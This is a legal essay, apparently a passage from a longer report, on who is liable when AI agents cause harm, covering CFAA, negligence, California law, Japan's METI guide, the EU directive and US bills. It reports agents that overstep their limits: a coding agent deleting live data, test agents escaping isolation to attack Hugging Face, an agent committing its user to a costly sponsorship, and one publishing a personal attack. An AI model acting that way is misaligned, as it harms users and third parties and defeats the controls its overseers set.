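Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that any intent to enter the password-protected parts of Amazon belonged to the user, because its Assistant acted at the user's direction. A company that wins with this argument also establishes that its customers did what the website objects to. Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against the users.

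Such a claim would be difficult against an ordinary shopper. Amazon allows customers into their own accounts, and *Van Buren* held that someone who enters a permitted area for an improper purpose does not exceed authorized access. Amazon would have to argue that it had withdrawn permission from customers who bring an agent, as a bank might bar a visitor who arrives armed. The argument is stronger against a user who returns with the agent disguised after a specific warning. Accepting it would also produce the result the Ninth Circuit invoked lenity to avoid.

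Contract claims are a more realistic danger. Amazon's customers have agreed to its Conditions of Use, and a customer who sends in an unidentified agent may be breaking them. Amazon is unlikely to sue a customer over a small purchase, but it can close an account that holds years of orders and saved payment details. It might also sue Perplexity for inducing customers to break their contracts. Perplexity would then bear the legal costs, but Amazon would first have to show that the customers were in breach.

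Goldman sees good arguments on both sides. If websites can easily make unwanted visits unlawful, people may face serious liability for not studying the terms of every site they open. But Amazon had said very clearly that it did not want these agents, and website owners need some power to refuse visitors, if only to stop attacks, though he expects owners to use that power too broadly.

Users are poorly placed to manage this risk because they may not know about the dispute. Someone who shopped with Comet the day after Perplexity's August 2025 update may have gone around Amazon's barrier without seeing it. Under the CFAA, that person could at least answer that they did not intend any unauthorized access, but liability for breach of contract does not usually depend on intent. In September 2026, Muse's users began to see a pop-up saying that an unauthorized agent was violating conditions "to which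 our customers have agreed".

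## Who answers when the agent does something nobody asked for?

An agent may carry out a user's harmless instruction by a harmful method that no person chose. Comet, by contrast, did what its users wanted, which was to shop on Amazon. Courts have issued few judgments yet on agents that do something unrequested while carrying out a task. For now, the answers come mainly from ordinary negligence law, a California statute, and a guide from Japan's economy ministry.

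### Two incidents in 2026

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live data and backups of PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car-rental businesses. According to the company's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude. It was doing routine work in a test environment when it had trouble with a login, and it tried to fix the problem by deleting stored data, which turned out to be live. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. The hosting company, Railway, later recovered the data, but rental businesses had meanwhile been serving customers without their booking records.

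The second incident happened in July, while OpenAI was testing how well experimental models could carry out cyberattacks. The agents were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but about 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, an online platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted about two and a half days and reached five customer datasets. Hugging Face thought the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The broadcaster KQED reported that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion itself, days before OpenAI linked the attack to its testing.

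OpenAI's instruction was less innocent than PocketOS's because OpenAI had told its agents to hack, though only within the test. PocketOS was the user, Cursor's maker was the deployer and Anthropic was the developer, whereas OpenAI filled all three roles in its own experiment. The Hugging Face attack therefore raises the question of whether anyone was careless, but not of how to divide responsibility between user, deployer and developer.

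### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two legal theories:

1. **Unfair competition.** California prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested its models under strict control, while it deliberately left out or removed safeguards during experiments. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.
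2. **Public nuisance.** This covers interference with rights that a community or a large number of people share. Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing endangers anyone who relies on a computer connected to the Internet.

Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to stop the alleged practices, give up any profits from them and remove the danger. He also seeks restitution and, Xinhua reports, $2,500 from each defendant for every violation of the unfair competition law. The number of violations could greatly affect the total. Bonta alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 incidents.

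Bonta calls the incident "OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face", as if the company itself had broken in. Neither of his two theories requires that, because a company can mislead the public about its safety practices, or create a public danger, without being the one who entered someone else's computers.

The nuisance theory is the more novel of the two. Public nuisance traditionally concerned blocked roads and polluted rivers, although in 2017 a California appeals court accepted a public nuisance claim against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes. OpenAI can argue that its agents intruded on particular companies and did not interfere with a right that everyone shares. Bonta will presumably answer that the danger is much wider than the attacks so far.

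Florida's attorney general has taken a more conventional approach in a separate lawsuit about ChatGPT, with claims for negligence and strict liability as well as public nuisance, according to ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO*. California did not plead negligence, probably because most of the immediate loss from the July attack fell on Hugging Face rather than the state. But much of Bonta's complaint reads like a negligence claim. He argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight.

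OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit seems to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) also quotes him as saying that OpenAI has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. Saying that other labs identified the same challenge may help OpenAI show that its precautions were normal for the industry, but makes it harder to argue that nobody could have expected the problem.

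### Why intent is the wrong place to look

If an angry employee had deleted PocketOS's data, the company could have sued for deliberate interference with its property. That claim would be much harder to bring over the agent's deletion, because no person meant to delete the data. The same lack of human intent prevents a finding of fraud when an agent invents a lie. The CFAA doesn't help either, because it requires intentional access.

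Intent also covers results a person knows are practically certain, and a claimant might rely on this. OpenAI allegedly knew that its models sometimes escaped, but knowing about a risk is different from knowing that this test would end in an attack on another company. The fact that OpenAI intended the agents to hack something doesn't help the claimant either, because it is not a wrong to attack a target one has set up for the purpose.

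The argument becomes stronger if a deployer learns that its agent deletes the live data nearly every time it gets a certain login error, but keeps running the agent on customers' systems. At some point, the next deletion is close enough to certain that a court could call it intended. Most unexpected acts by agents will never be that predictable.

Negligence fits better because each party answers for its own carelessness. If the deployer left out a safeguard, that omission is the deployer's own conduct, whatever the agent did afterwards.

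### Negligence by the user, the deployer and the developer

A claimant first has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care. Under California's broad default rule, as described in the Legislature's analysis of a 2025 AI bill, people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care in managing their property or person. Running an agent on one's own computers falls within this rule fairly easily.

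The kind of loss can be a bigger obstacle. American courts often reject negligence claims by people who have lost only money, without injury or property damage. In 2019 the California Supreme Court refused to let local businesses recover income they lost after a huge gas leak near Los Angeles drove residents away. A rental business that lost a weekend's bookings because of PocketOS's agent could face the same objection. It would do better to sue under its contract with PocketOS, if the contract doesn't exclude such losses.

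#### What they could foresee

Defendants will often argue that they could not have foreseen what the agent did. Herbosch (2025), in *Liability for AI Agents*, accepts that developers and deployers cannot fully anticipate the outcomes AI produces. But the law usually requires only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it happened.

The classic British example is *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963). Workers in Edinburgh left a manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and the explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have predicted an explosion, but a lamp could obviously burn a child, and the House of Lords held that this was enough for liability.

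By the same reasoning, Cursor's maker did not need to foresee that an agent would respond to a login problem by deleting a rental company's bookings. It may be enough that the company could foresee that an agent with permission to delete data might delete the wrong data. The more generally a court describes the harm, the easier it is to foresee. But if the description is as general as "the agent might do something bad", almost any harm would be foreseeable, and foreseeability would no longer limit a deployer's liability.

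Published research and earlier incidents help a court choose a sensible level of detail. *Position: AI Agents & Liability*, a 2024 paper, proposes using technical research on the autonomy, complexity and adaptability of AI systems to identify foreseeable harms and reasonable steps developers can take against them. After the PocketOS incident, a deployer can hardly claim that nobody had thought an agent might delete live data.

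A user may also learn of the danger during a task. The Australian who asked his agent for a place in a gym class perhaps could not have expected it to bump another customer. Once he knew it had, he had good reason to stop it or give it stricter instructions.

#### What they could have done about it

Someone who causes foreseeable harm is not negligent if they had no reasonable way to prevent it. American judges sometimes compare the burden of a precaution with the loss it would avoid, following *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947). In that case, a barge broke loose in New York Harbor and sank while the employee responsible for it was away. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that omitting a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L. The barge's owner should have kept someone on board during working hours,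 so it had to bear part of the loss.

An agent that works overnight with nobody watching resembles the barge. Suppose that one in every 10,000 deletions by a coding agent is a serious mistake, and that each mistake causes an average loss of $50,000. The expected loss is then $5 per deletion. If a person checking each deletion would catch half the mistakes, the check saves $2.50 on average and may cost 20 cents in the person's time, so leaving it out would be negligent under Hand's test. A similar check every time the agent reads a file would probably cost more than it saved, and users would soon approve everything without looking. These figures are invented, but a deployer that logs millions of tasks is in a good position to estimate real ones.

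An ordinary user can take relatively few precautions. Someone who asks for concert tickets can set a price limit, avoid connecting accounts that the task doesn't need, and read warnings before dismissing them. A court is unlikely to expect that person to study how the model behaves. It would expect more from a software company, which can separate test systems from live ones, restrict what the agent can reach, and store backups elsewhere. If PocketOS failed to take these steps, its carelessness could reduce any damages it won from the other companies.

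The **deployer** usually has the most useful controls. It can require approval for actions that are hard to undo, limit the agent's permissions, watch for unusual behaviour and stop a task that has gone wrong. It should also warn customers about dangers they may not notice. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Agentic AI Part II* gives the example of an agent that enters other companies' systems on its own initiative. A claimant might argue that the vendor failed to warn its business customers of that risk. The law firm also expects courts to consider whether companies chose their AI vendor carefully, which could count against a business that bought the cheapest agent without testing it.

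The **developer** is further from the harm. It may not know which tools the deployer has connected, and the same model may write poems for one customer and manage servers for another. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, sees essential gaps in liability for the acts of AI agents, especially regarding model developers. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's reassurance to developers concerns unforeseeable uses of their models, but in the PocketOS incident the model behaved surprisingly in ordinary use. If a developer's own tests show that a model tends to remove obstacles by destructive means, the developer may be the only party that knows. It can train the model differently, warn deployers or delay the release.

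### Does the agent's choice break the chain?

A defendant may admit to being careless but argue that the agent's decision was the real cause. Courts sometimes accept that a later event has broken the chain of causation. If a shop forgets to lock its back door and a burglar uses the opportunity to poison the neighbour's dog, the shop's carelessness made the poisoning possible. Few judges would hold the shop liable, though, because the burglar made a free and deliberate choice that had little to do with the danger of an unlocked door.

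An agent also chooses between possible actions, sometimes in ways its maker cannot predict. The defendant may argue that if a human assistant's decision to poison a dog would break the chain of causation, an agent's equally surprising decision should too.

A defendant may argue that the agent's own choice broke the chain of causation, as a burglar's choice can when a shop is sued over a break-in. One answer is that the victim can still sue the burglar, whereas courts cannot shift responsibility to software. If the agent's choice broke the chain, nobody would be responsible, and the companies that gave their agents the most freedom would escape liability most often. This is a good policy reason to reject the argument, but it doesn't prove that the defendant caused the harm.

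The better answer is that even a human choice does not break the chain of causation if the defendant should have guarded against that very choice. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), three officers were supervising young offenders working on an island. The officers went to bed, and seven of the boys escaped at night, took one yacht and damaged another. The boys acted deliberately, and the yacht's owner could have sued them. The House of Lords still held that the government could be liable, because the officers were there to prevent an escape, and boys escaping from an island were very likely to take a boat.

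This closely resembles the Hugging Face attack. A company isolates hacking agents because they might otherwise hack something outside, so if it carelessly fails to contain them, it cannot easily argue that their decision to leave was an independent cause. Likewise, a confirmation step exists to stop an agent from making a bad deletion, so the agent's bad deletion does not excuse a deployer that left the step out.

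The argument is stronger when the harm has little to do with the defendant's particular mistake. Suppose a deployer carelessly lets its ticket agent spend more than the user's limit, and the agent instead sends an insulting e-mail to the venue. The missing spending control did not lead to the e-mail. Also, if a user reads a clear warning that an action will erase the live data and approves it anyway, the deployer has a much better defence than if the agent acted alone.

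Claimants also have to prove that a precaution would have prevented the harm, which may be harder than answering the point about autonomy. Requiring approval would not have prevented the deletion if the user approves every request. Claimants will also struggle to show that better training would have prevented a particular mistake, because the same model may delete the data on one attempt and request help on the next. They will need records of what the agent did and why, which the defendants usually hold. Srinivasan argues that policymakers should require systems for tracing agents' actions before serious harm forces courts to improvise.

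### California's ban on the autonomy defence

California's AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, rules out the simplest defense, that the AI did the damage on its own. According to Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, this "shall not be a defense" for a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the claimant.

Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" when the governor signed it (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025). The law firm Baker Botts more accurately describes the prohibition as "narrow but targeted", because the section removes one defence and does not make anyone liable. A claimant still has to prove negligence or some other wrong, and the defendant may still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability and the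 fault of others. In September 2025, shortly before the bill passed, the state Senate amended it to clarify which defences and evidence remained available.

In a case like PocketOS's, the section would work roughly like this:

| What a deployer might argue | Still allowed? |
|---|---|
| The agent decided to delete the data by itself, so we are not responsible | No |
| No reasonable company could have expected an agent to do this | Yes |
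| A confirmation step would not have prevented the deletion | Yes |
| The customer gave the agent access to live data and kept no separate backups | Yes |

The first two arguments are harder to separate than the statute implies. A deployer can argue that the agent's behaviour was too unusual for anyone to foresee, and it will probably use the agent's autonomy as evidence. Judges will have to let the deployer explain how the agent came to act as it did, but reject the agent's autonomy as an excuse in itself. Defendants have therefore lost little of substance, though the bare claim that the agent acted on its own might have persuaded some juries.

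The section also does not determine which party is responsible. It bars developers, deployers and users from making the same argument, including the private person who asked for the tickets, but each of them can still blame the other two.

It is unclear whether AB 316 applies to California's own suit against OpenAI. The section concerns harm to the plaintiff, which in this case is the people of California, but the agents attacked Hugging Face. This may not matter much, because Bonta accuses OpenAI of its own careless and deceptive conduct. He made the same argument in political terms when he announced the suit, saying, "I reject the notion that we can pass off the blame to machines" (Wells, 2026, *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*).

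The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, has also refused to treat AI agents as independent actors. This fits the law the agency enforces, under which a business practice can be deceptive even if nobody meant to deceive. A company whose AI sales agent invents a discount could not defend itself by saying the agent made it up. But the chairman's position concerns enforcement. It does not bind judges, a later chairman could change it, and private claimants cannot sue under the FTC Act.

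### Japan's guide: checking the AI or relying on it

Japan has not passed a law like AB 316. Instead, its economy ministry, METI, convened experts to explain how existing law applies. The resulting *Guidance on the Interpretation and Application of Civil Liability* (2026), which METI published in April, does not bind the courts. It deals mainly with negligence under Article 709 of the Civil Code and with harm to third parties, and leaves disputes between a business and its AI supplier mostly to their contract.

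The experts saw that the usual way of judging negligence breaks down when no person makes the final decision. They therefore divided AI into two categories, depending on how people use it:

| | AI that assists human judgment | AI that people rely on in place of their own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Final decision | A person makes it | The system may make it alone |
| Duty of the business using the AI | To check and use the output with the care the task normally requires | To design the whole work process properly and keep its risks low |
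| Duty of the developer and deployer | Mainly to explain the AI's limits, and sometimes to design against risks that users cannot easily see | To meet a higher standard of safe design, and to explain where people should still be involved |
| METI's example | Image generation | Product inspection |

METI thinks most AI currently belongs in the first category, where using AI neither raises nor lowers the care that a business owes. The developer or deployer is seldom liable, because a person's decision normally comes between the AI's output and the harm. The experts cite a 2018 case in which a car navigation system guided a driver down a narrow road, where overhanging trees scratched the car. The Fukushima District Court held that the manufacturers were not liable, because the driver should have judged whether the road was safe.

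The manufacturers in the navigation case won because a person decided to drive on. By that reasoning, an agent's developer and deployer lose this protection if the agent decides and acts without anyone in between, which is awkward for companies that advertise how independent their agents are. The agent's autonomy then connects them more closely to the harm, contrary to the broken-chain argument.

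For the second category, METI drew on cases about cash machines. In 1993 and 2003, the Supreme Court of Japan considered banks' responsibility when someone withdrew money with another person's card or passbook and the correct PIN. Because no bank employee approved these withdrawals, the court considered whether the bank had taken care in setting up and managing the whole system, rather than whether an employee had been careless.

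A business cannot move itself into this category just by not checking. METI sets two conditions. First, there must be a need to leave the decision to the AI, because doing so brings benefits that would be hard to achieve if people were involved. Second, the AI must normally be at least as accurate and safe as a reasonable person doing the same work. The business can meet the second condition by combining the AI with human checks or other systems.

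#### The celebrity in the advertisement

In METI's image-generation example, an employee of a clothing company uses AI to make an advertisement. The employee names no celebrity in the prompt, but one picture closely resembles a star known throughout Japan. The employee does not notice the resemblance, and the company uses the picture in its main advertisement. The star claims damages under Japanese law, which protects the commercial value of a famous person's image.

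This AI only assists, because someone has to decide whether a picture is safe to publish. The employee was probably negligent, since a simple check would have revealed the resemblance, and the company is liable as the employer. The answer might be different if the picture resembled a performer known in only one region. METI thinks the image generator's developer is unlikely to be liable. The developer had trained the model on about a billion images, had taken steps to stop it from reproducing them, and had received no reports of pictures resembling the star.

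METI next supposes that the employee recognises the star and uses the picture deliberately. The star might then accuse the developer of assisting the employee. The experts compare this with a 2001 Supreme Court case about a company that leased karaoke machines to bars. The court held that the company should have checked that a bar had at least applied for a music licence before delivering the machine, because infringement was otherwise very likely. An image generator has many lawful uses, so METI would not require its developer to vet every customer. If the star complained and the developer carried on as before, it would be easier to find the developer negligent.

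In a third version, the developer trains its model on labelled pictures of celebrities and sells it as a way to generate such pictures. METI thinks selling the product could itself infringe the celebrities' rights. The developer becomes the actor because of what it built and how it promoted the product, even though customers write the prompts.

#### The blade in the bag

In METI's product-inspection example, a company uses X-rays and AI to look for metal in newly made bags. Under certain conditions the AI detects about 98% of objects at least one millimetre in size, and it sends uncertain images to human inspectors. The combined process is more accurate than human inspection and takes about half the time. After three years without a serious mistake, it misses a two-centimetre cutter blade hidden behind part of a bag, and the blade injures a customer.

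Here the inspection company can properly rely on the AI and did not have to recheck every image the AI had passed. The missed blade does not by itself make the company negligent. The customer would need to show a fault in the process, such as too few experienced inspectors or a failure to notice that the model was getting worse. The AI's developer is also unlikely to be liable if the system met the agreed standard and was at least as good as a reasonable inspector.

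METI's approach is fair when the system is good, since human inspectors also miss things and courts do not expect them to be perfect. It also means a victim may have no negligence claim even when everyone agrees that the AI made a mistake.

#### What this settles for agents

METI included an AI agent only as a supplementary example, and warned that it was still difficult to describe each party's liability in detail. In the example, a company that sells online courses uses an agent to answer customers. The company's internal records show that a course does not qualify for a public subsidy, but the agent finds more general information on the Internet, tells a customer that the course does qualify, and recommends buying it. The customer enrols and then learns that the course does not qualify.

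The agent might belong in either category. Shorter waiting times and answers at night could justify relying on it, but only if the whole process is as accurate as a competent employee. METI suggests that the company might have to pass questions about the subsidy to a person, because the subsidy matters so much to the customer's decision. It might also have to tell customers that an AI is answering and may be wrong. If the agent is not accurate enough to rely on, the company should have had an employee check the answer. The agent's supplier may be liable if it failed to make the agent handle outside information properly or to explain the risks. Even for an agent that only assists, the supplier may need to build in safeguards if the agent tends to behave unexpectedly and the supplier's customers can't easily deal with the danger.

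Under the two conditions, the answer is fairly clear for an agent that can delete live data. People can confirm a deletion in seconds, so there is usually little need to leave that decision to the agent. Under METI's approach, a business that left it to the agent would probably have been careless towards third parties such as its customers. Reading and testing code is different, because the volume of work may justify relying on the agent. The same agent could therefore fall into one category for some steps and the other for the rest.

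The guide is less useful for dividing responsibility along the chain from developer to user. The experts did not consider open-source AI, or cases in which the developer, the deployer and the business using the AI are all separate companies, as they were at PocketOS. Their "business users" do not include private individuals, so the person who asks an agent for concert tickets gets no guidance on how much care to take.

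Proof is also difficult. The AI companies hold most of the records and may resist producing them by claiming trade secrets. METI notes that Japanese courts have sometimes made proof easier for claimants in technical cases. In 1957 the Supreme Court allowed a patient infected by an injection to win without proving whether the doctor had used a defective solution or failed to disinfect the equipment. A similar approach would help someone who can show that an agent's deployer must have made one of two mistakes but not which one. METI would reserve such help for exceptional cases.

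Under Japanese product liability law, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, so the customer injured by the blade can also claim against the bag's manufacturer. The customer who bought the wrong course doesn't have this option, because the law covers only physical goods and the agent is purely software.

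## How do new laws and legal scholars divide responsibility?

Lawmakers can avoid much of the argument about who acted by basing liability on something easier to prove, such as a defect. For example, someone whose kitchen burns because of a faulty toaster does not have to show whose act started the fire. Japan limits liability for defects to physical goods, and the European Union is about to drop the same limit.

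### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The EU adopted its revised Product Liability Directive in October 2024 to replace its 1985 rules. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it applies to products that reach the market or enter service after that date. The old rules still govern earlier products, but the directive's preamble treats a product as newly released when an update, or an AI system's continued learning, substantially modifies it. An agent released in November 2026 may therefore fall under the new rules after an update that substantially modifies it.

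The directive expressly includes software. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems, whether they run on the customer's device or in the cloud. The directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, and it does not treat information as a product. It therefore applies more clearly to an agent that deletes files than to a chatbot that wrongly advises its user to delete them, because the chatbot's company can argue that it supplied only information.

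#### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, or who has one made and sells it under their own name. A deployer that builds an agent on another company's model is therefore the agent's manufacturer. The model's developer may be liable too, as the maker of a defective component. If both are liable, the injured person can claim the full amount from either.

A business can also become the manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product, outside the original maker's control, and then supplying it or putting it into service. Unless product safety rules set their own threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the maker's risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. A clinic that gives a general office agent control of its medication pumps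 would probably count as the manufacturer, but a person who asks a shopping agent for concert tickets would not, because they have not modified the product.

#### What the claimant has to prove

The claimant must prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts consider the product's foreseeable use, its cyber-security, and any ability to keep learning after its release. A company that still controls its software's updates cannot defend itself by showing that the software was safe when it was sold. It can usually escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence.

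Most claimants could not prove a defect in a language model without help, so the directive makes it easier. A claimant with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If the technology still makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant needs to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

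One objection is that having to prove a "defect" makes carelessness matter again. To show that an agent was less safe than people are entitled to expect, a claimant will probably compare it with what a sensible company would have built, and an agent that makes one bad deletion in 10,000 may meet that standard. But the claimant does not have to find out who at the company made the mistake or what they knew. If someone asks an agent to sort the family photographs and it erases them, a court could well call that an obvious malfunction, and the company would have to explain it.

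#### What harm it covers

The directive's main weakness is that it covers few kinds of harm. Only human beings can claim, and only for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, or loss of data. The directive excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Financial loss counts only if it results from one of the listed harms.

| What the agent does | Can the victim use the directive? |
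|---|---|
| Erases a family's only copies of its photographs | Yes |
| Turns off a home's heating in January, so that a pipe bursts | Yes |
| Erases a car-rental company's bookings | No, because a company is claiming and the data is for work |
| Pays $110 for tickets when the limit was $100 | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| Forwards private messages to a stranger | Not for the breach of privacy alone |

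Most disputes over AI agents so far would fall outside it, including those over PocketOS's lost data and Amazon's complaint about Comet. Those claimants have to rely on other law, where they may still need to prove that someone was at fault or that a particular company acted.

The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discussed the resulting gaps with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, as part of renewed calls for European rules on AI liability. By then, recent incidents had drawn attention to harm that agents cause during testing, before a company sells anything. The Product Liability Directive fits those incidents poorly because it applies to products that have been put on the market or into service.

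### Washington: lawsuits or new rules

The Trump administration has argued that existing liability law works better than new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made this case to Congress in September, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Stanciuc (2026) in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*. Bessent said the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate".

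Lawsuits can deter a company only if claimants have a reasonable chance of winning. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, told Bloomberg that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law". The CFAA, for example, requires intent, and negligence claims cover only some of the remaining cases. Taken literally, Bessent's sentence describes a stricter rule than most American claimants can now use.

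Besides the administration's lawsuits, its Super Intelligence Force, a White House body, told AI companies in October to report incidents and repair any harm. By early December it had given companies that build the most advanced models until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026). Their article, *The strongest AI bills yet*, also describes the administration's current approach as, in effect, requiring approval before an advanced model is released.

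#### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, two Democrats and one Republican, have proposed a SAFE AI Act for the most advanced models. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) announced an outline on 19 November, and Targeted News Service reported that the sponsors released draft text on 2 December. The proposal, which is still a discussion draft, would let states adopt stronger protections.

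According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule fits the Hugging Face attack well, because OpenAI was testing its own models and the victim had no part in the test. It also fits an incident that Anthropic disclosed in October, in which its models sent a fake tip to the police during testing. Neither claimant would have to show that the company intended the harm.

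The rule is harder to apply once customers are using the model, because a court has to know whose intention counts. Suppose a user tells an agent to flood a restaurant with false complaints, which the developer did not intend. If the rule applies, the developer has to pay for harm the user caused deliberately. If it does not, developers will search every prompt for signs that the user wanted the harm, and courts will again have to examine users' instructions.

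The sensible reading of "unintended" is that nobody in the chain intended the action. Developers would then be liable mainly where intent-based rules leave the victim with no one to sue. This would still put a heavy burden on a developer whose model behaved badly because of a deployer's poor instructions, unless the developer could recover the damages from the deployer. Even if Congress passed the law soon, most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

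#### Other proposals in Congress

Members of Congress disagree about how much fault a claimant should have to prove. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported on 7 October that Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. According to Stanciuc, the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy is closer to a negligence standard because it would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking skills.

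The *AI LEAD Act* takes an approach similar to Europe's. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, it would apply product liability law to AI systems and let private claimants, state attorneys general and the US Attorney General sue developers over defective designs or missing warnings. The bill covers developers and deployers in separate sections, as does a broader draft from Senator Blackburn's office.

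These bills are mostly aimed at companies. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that a bipartisan group of senators would go further and impose civil and criminal liability on both the makers and the users of advanced models for the models' misuse. Criminal liability would make the division of responsibility more important, because damages are easier to split between parties than a prison sentence.

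### Who chose the means?

Legal scholars have mostly tried to adapt existing law. In *Acting with AI*, Yao divides responsibility according to how much of the method the user chose. The more closely the user directs the steps, the stronger the case for holding the user responsible for the result. If the user sets only a goal and the agent picks a harmful way to reach it, responsibility shifts towards the developer or deployer.

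This follows the distinction between employees and independent contractors, but Yao applies it to the particular step that caused the harm and not to the whole incident. A court would look for the answers to four questions in the agent's log:

1. Did a person set an overall goal?
2. Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the harmful step, as a means to an end?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and the permissions it had received?
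4. Did the agent take a high-risk step without asking, for example one that was irreversible, affected an outsider or had legal consequences?

If the step was a means to the user's goal but the user had not authorised it, the court applies the contractor rule, which makes the user responsible only for means they controlled or knowingly approved. If the step had no connection to the goal, the agent has drifted, and Yao would release the user altogether and hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. The fourth question identifies steps for which the agent should have obtained confirmation, rather than sorting the cases.

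#### The Davos sponsorship

Yao tests the approach on an incident that *The New York Times* reported in March 2026. Sebastian Heyneman had asked an AI agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent negotiated with a Swiss businessman and agreed that Heyneman would pay 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000, for a corporate sponsorship. When Heyneman said he could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him. He eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend.

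The sponsorship was a way of getting into Davos, so the agent had not drifted from its goal. But a request for meetings does not normally authorise a five-figure payment. Yao would therefore ask whether the companies had set a spending cap or required the agent to ask before committing its user to pay. If Heyneman had knowingly given the agent general authority to make contracts, his own carelessness could reduce what he recovered.

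Some incidents involve several acts that need to be judged separately. In February 2026 a software maintainer rejected code written by an AI agent, and the agent reportedly published a personal attack on him. Its operator had told it to find bugs, respond to other programmers and write a blog, but had not reviewed the post. Yao considers the operator's lawful instruction, the writing of the attack and its publication separately. The operator's responsibility depends on how much freedom they knowingly gave the agent and whether they ignored warning signs. The responsibility of the companies involved depends on whether they allowed the agent to publish factual claims about people without any review.

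#### Does this reward vague instructions?

A user who carefully explains every step takes on more responsibility under this approach than one who types "sort it out" and leaves the agent unsupervised. That seems backwards, since the careful user has probably reduced the risk. The approach would also give users a reason to say as little as possible.

Yao replies that giving an agent freedom is a choice, and the log records it. If the product explains the danger and the user switches on an autonomous mode anyway, the user may bear a larger share of the loss. The warning must be specific and proportionate to the risk, and a general setting such as "send replies automatically" does not authorise the agent to invent accusations about a stranger. This largely meets the objection for users who change a clearly labelled setting, but it helps less when a product is autonomous from the start, because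 the user never has to choose.

The contractor analogy is also incomplete. A householder escapes liability for a plumber's mistake partly because the neighbour can sue the plumber. If the user is not liable for the means the agent chose, a court still has to explain why the deployer or developer takes the plumber's place. Yao compares the developer to someone who gave a contractor dangerous tools without limiting their use. That is a good argument for finding the developer careless, but it does not show that the developer did the act. It also gives little guidance on how to divide the loss between a developer and a separate deployer.

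DeMott and Yao disagree more sharply about drift. DeMott thinks a malfunctioning program can never be on a "frolic" that frees the business using it from responsibility, but Yao uses that word for an agent that abandons its user's goal. If a shop's sales agent starts insulting customers for no reason connected with selling, the shop remains responsible under DeMott's view, while under Yao's the claim moves to the developer.

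Strict liability for the developer may also be hard to establish in the United States, where the standard summary of product liability law defines a product mainly as tangible property. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies to continue, but only so far as they concerned the design of its app, not the ideas its chatbots expressed.

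#### A standard for companies

To make these questions easier to answer, Yao proposes a "Reasonable Agent" standard. A company would have to make its agent ask before taking high-risk steps, show users how reliable its advice is, check during long tasks that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep secure logs. A judge could see whether these features existed without understanding how the model works.

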